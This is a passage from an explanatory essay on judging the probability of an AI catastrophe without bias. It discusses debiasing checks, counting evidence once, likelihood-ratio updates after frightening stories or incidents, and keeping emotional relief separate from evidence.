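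Arguing the opposite may also distort catastrophe estimates. One explanation for why it works is that it makes people less certain, which moves their answers towards the middle of the scale. This helps people who are too sure of their trivia answers. But the middle of a probability scale is 50%, so the exercise could raise a well-founded estimate from 1% to 5% without revealing any new danger. The programmer should change her number only if she finds an argument she had overlooked or misjudged.

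Finally, she can make the estimate again on another day without looking at the first. This may reveal the effect of a passing mood, but not of a liking that has lasted for months. It also shows how much her answers vary for no reason. If she says 5%, 9% and 4% within two weeks, with no news in between, she shouldn't read much into a change of a few points.

None of these experiments had participants estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. The closest is King and Slovic's study of new products, in which listing risks and benefits roughly halved the correlation between risk and benefit ratings. We also know little about how long such improvements last. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found only 12 studies that adequately tested whether improvements lasted at least 14 days, and only one of those tested whether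 the improvements carried over to other tasks.

Practice is unlikely to solve the problem either. Weather forecasters predict rain very accurately, partly because they soon find out whether they were right. But in one study that Axt and To describe, forecasters were more overconfident than students about general knowledge. People who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe get no such feedback, so they can use the checks to find a bad reason for changing an estimate but not to confirm that the estimate is right.

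### Fear and relief

The same checks apply to estimates that rise. If a man reads a frightening short story about AI and raises his estimate of catastrophe from 5% to 20%, the change requires a likelihood ratio of 4.75. He would need an observation almost five times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not, and a story contains no such observation. It might describe a route to catastrophe that he had never considered, which could justify some increase, but he should be able to explain that route without the frightening details.

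A real incident is evidence, but he should count it only once. If it has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, it raises an estimate of 10% to 14%. If he reads ten articles about it and multiplies his odds by 1.5 after each, he will reach 86%. He can also ask whether the incident would have worried him as much at a company he admires, and whether he would have lowered his estimate if the year had passed without an incident.

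People can also dislike AI for reasons that have no bearing on catastrophe. An illustrator who has lost work to image generators has good reason to resent AI, but her lost income is not evidence that AI will cause human extinction. Disappointment with what AI can do may distort risk estimates less than fear does, since Finucane and colleagues found that reading about low benefits did not make people see more risk in nuclear power or food preservatives.

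Some people find the thought of an AI catastrophe very distressing. They may feel better after talking to friends, getting professional help, reading less news or starting to work on the problem. This relief is worth having for its own sake, but it is not evidence that a catastrophe has become less likely. People also do not have to lower their estimate to justify feeling better. Someone can believe that the chance is 10%, do what they can about it and still enjoy their life.

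When he is calmer, he may notice that fear had led him to overrate an argument, and lower his estimate for that reason. In that case, he should be able to identify the argument and explain what was wrong with it. His estimate should still be 10% if the only change is that he sleeps better.
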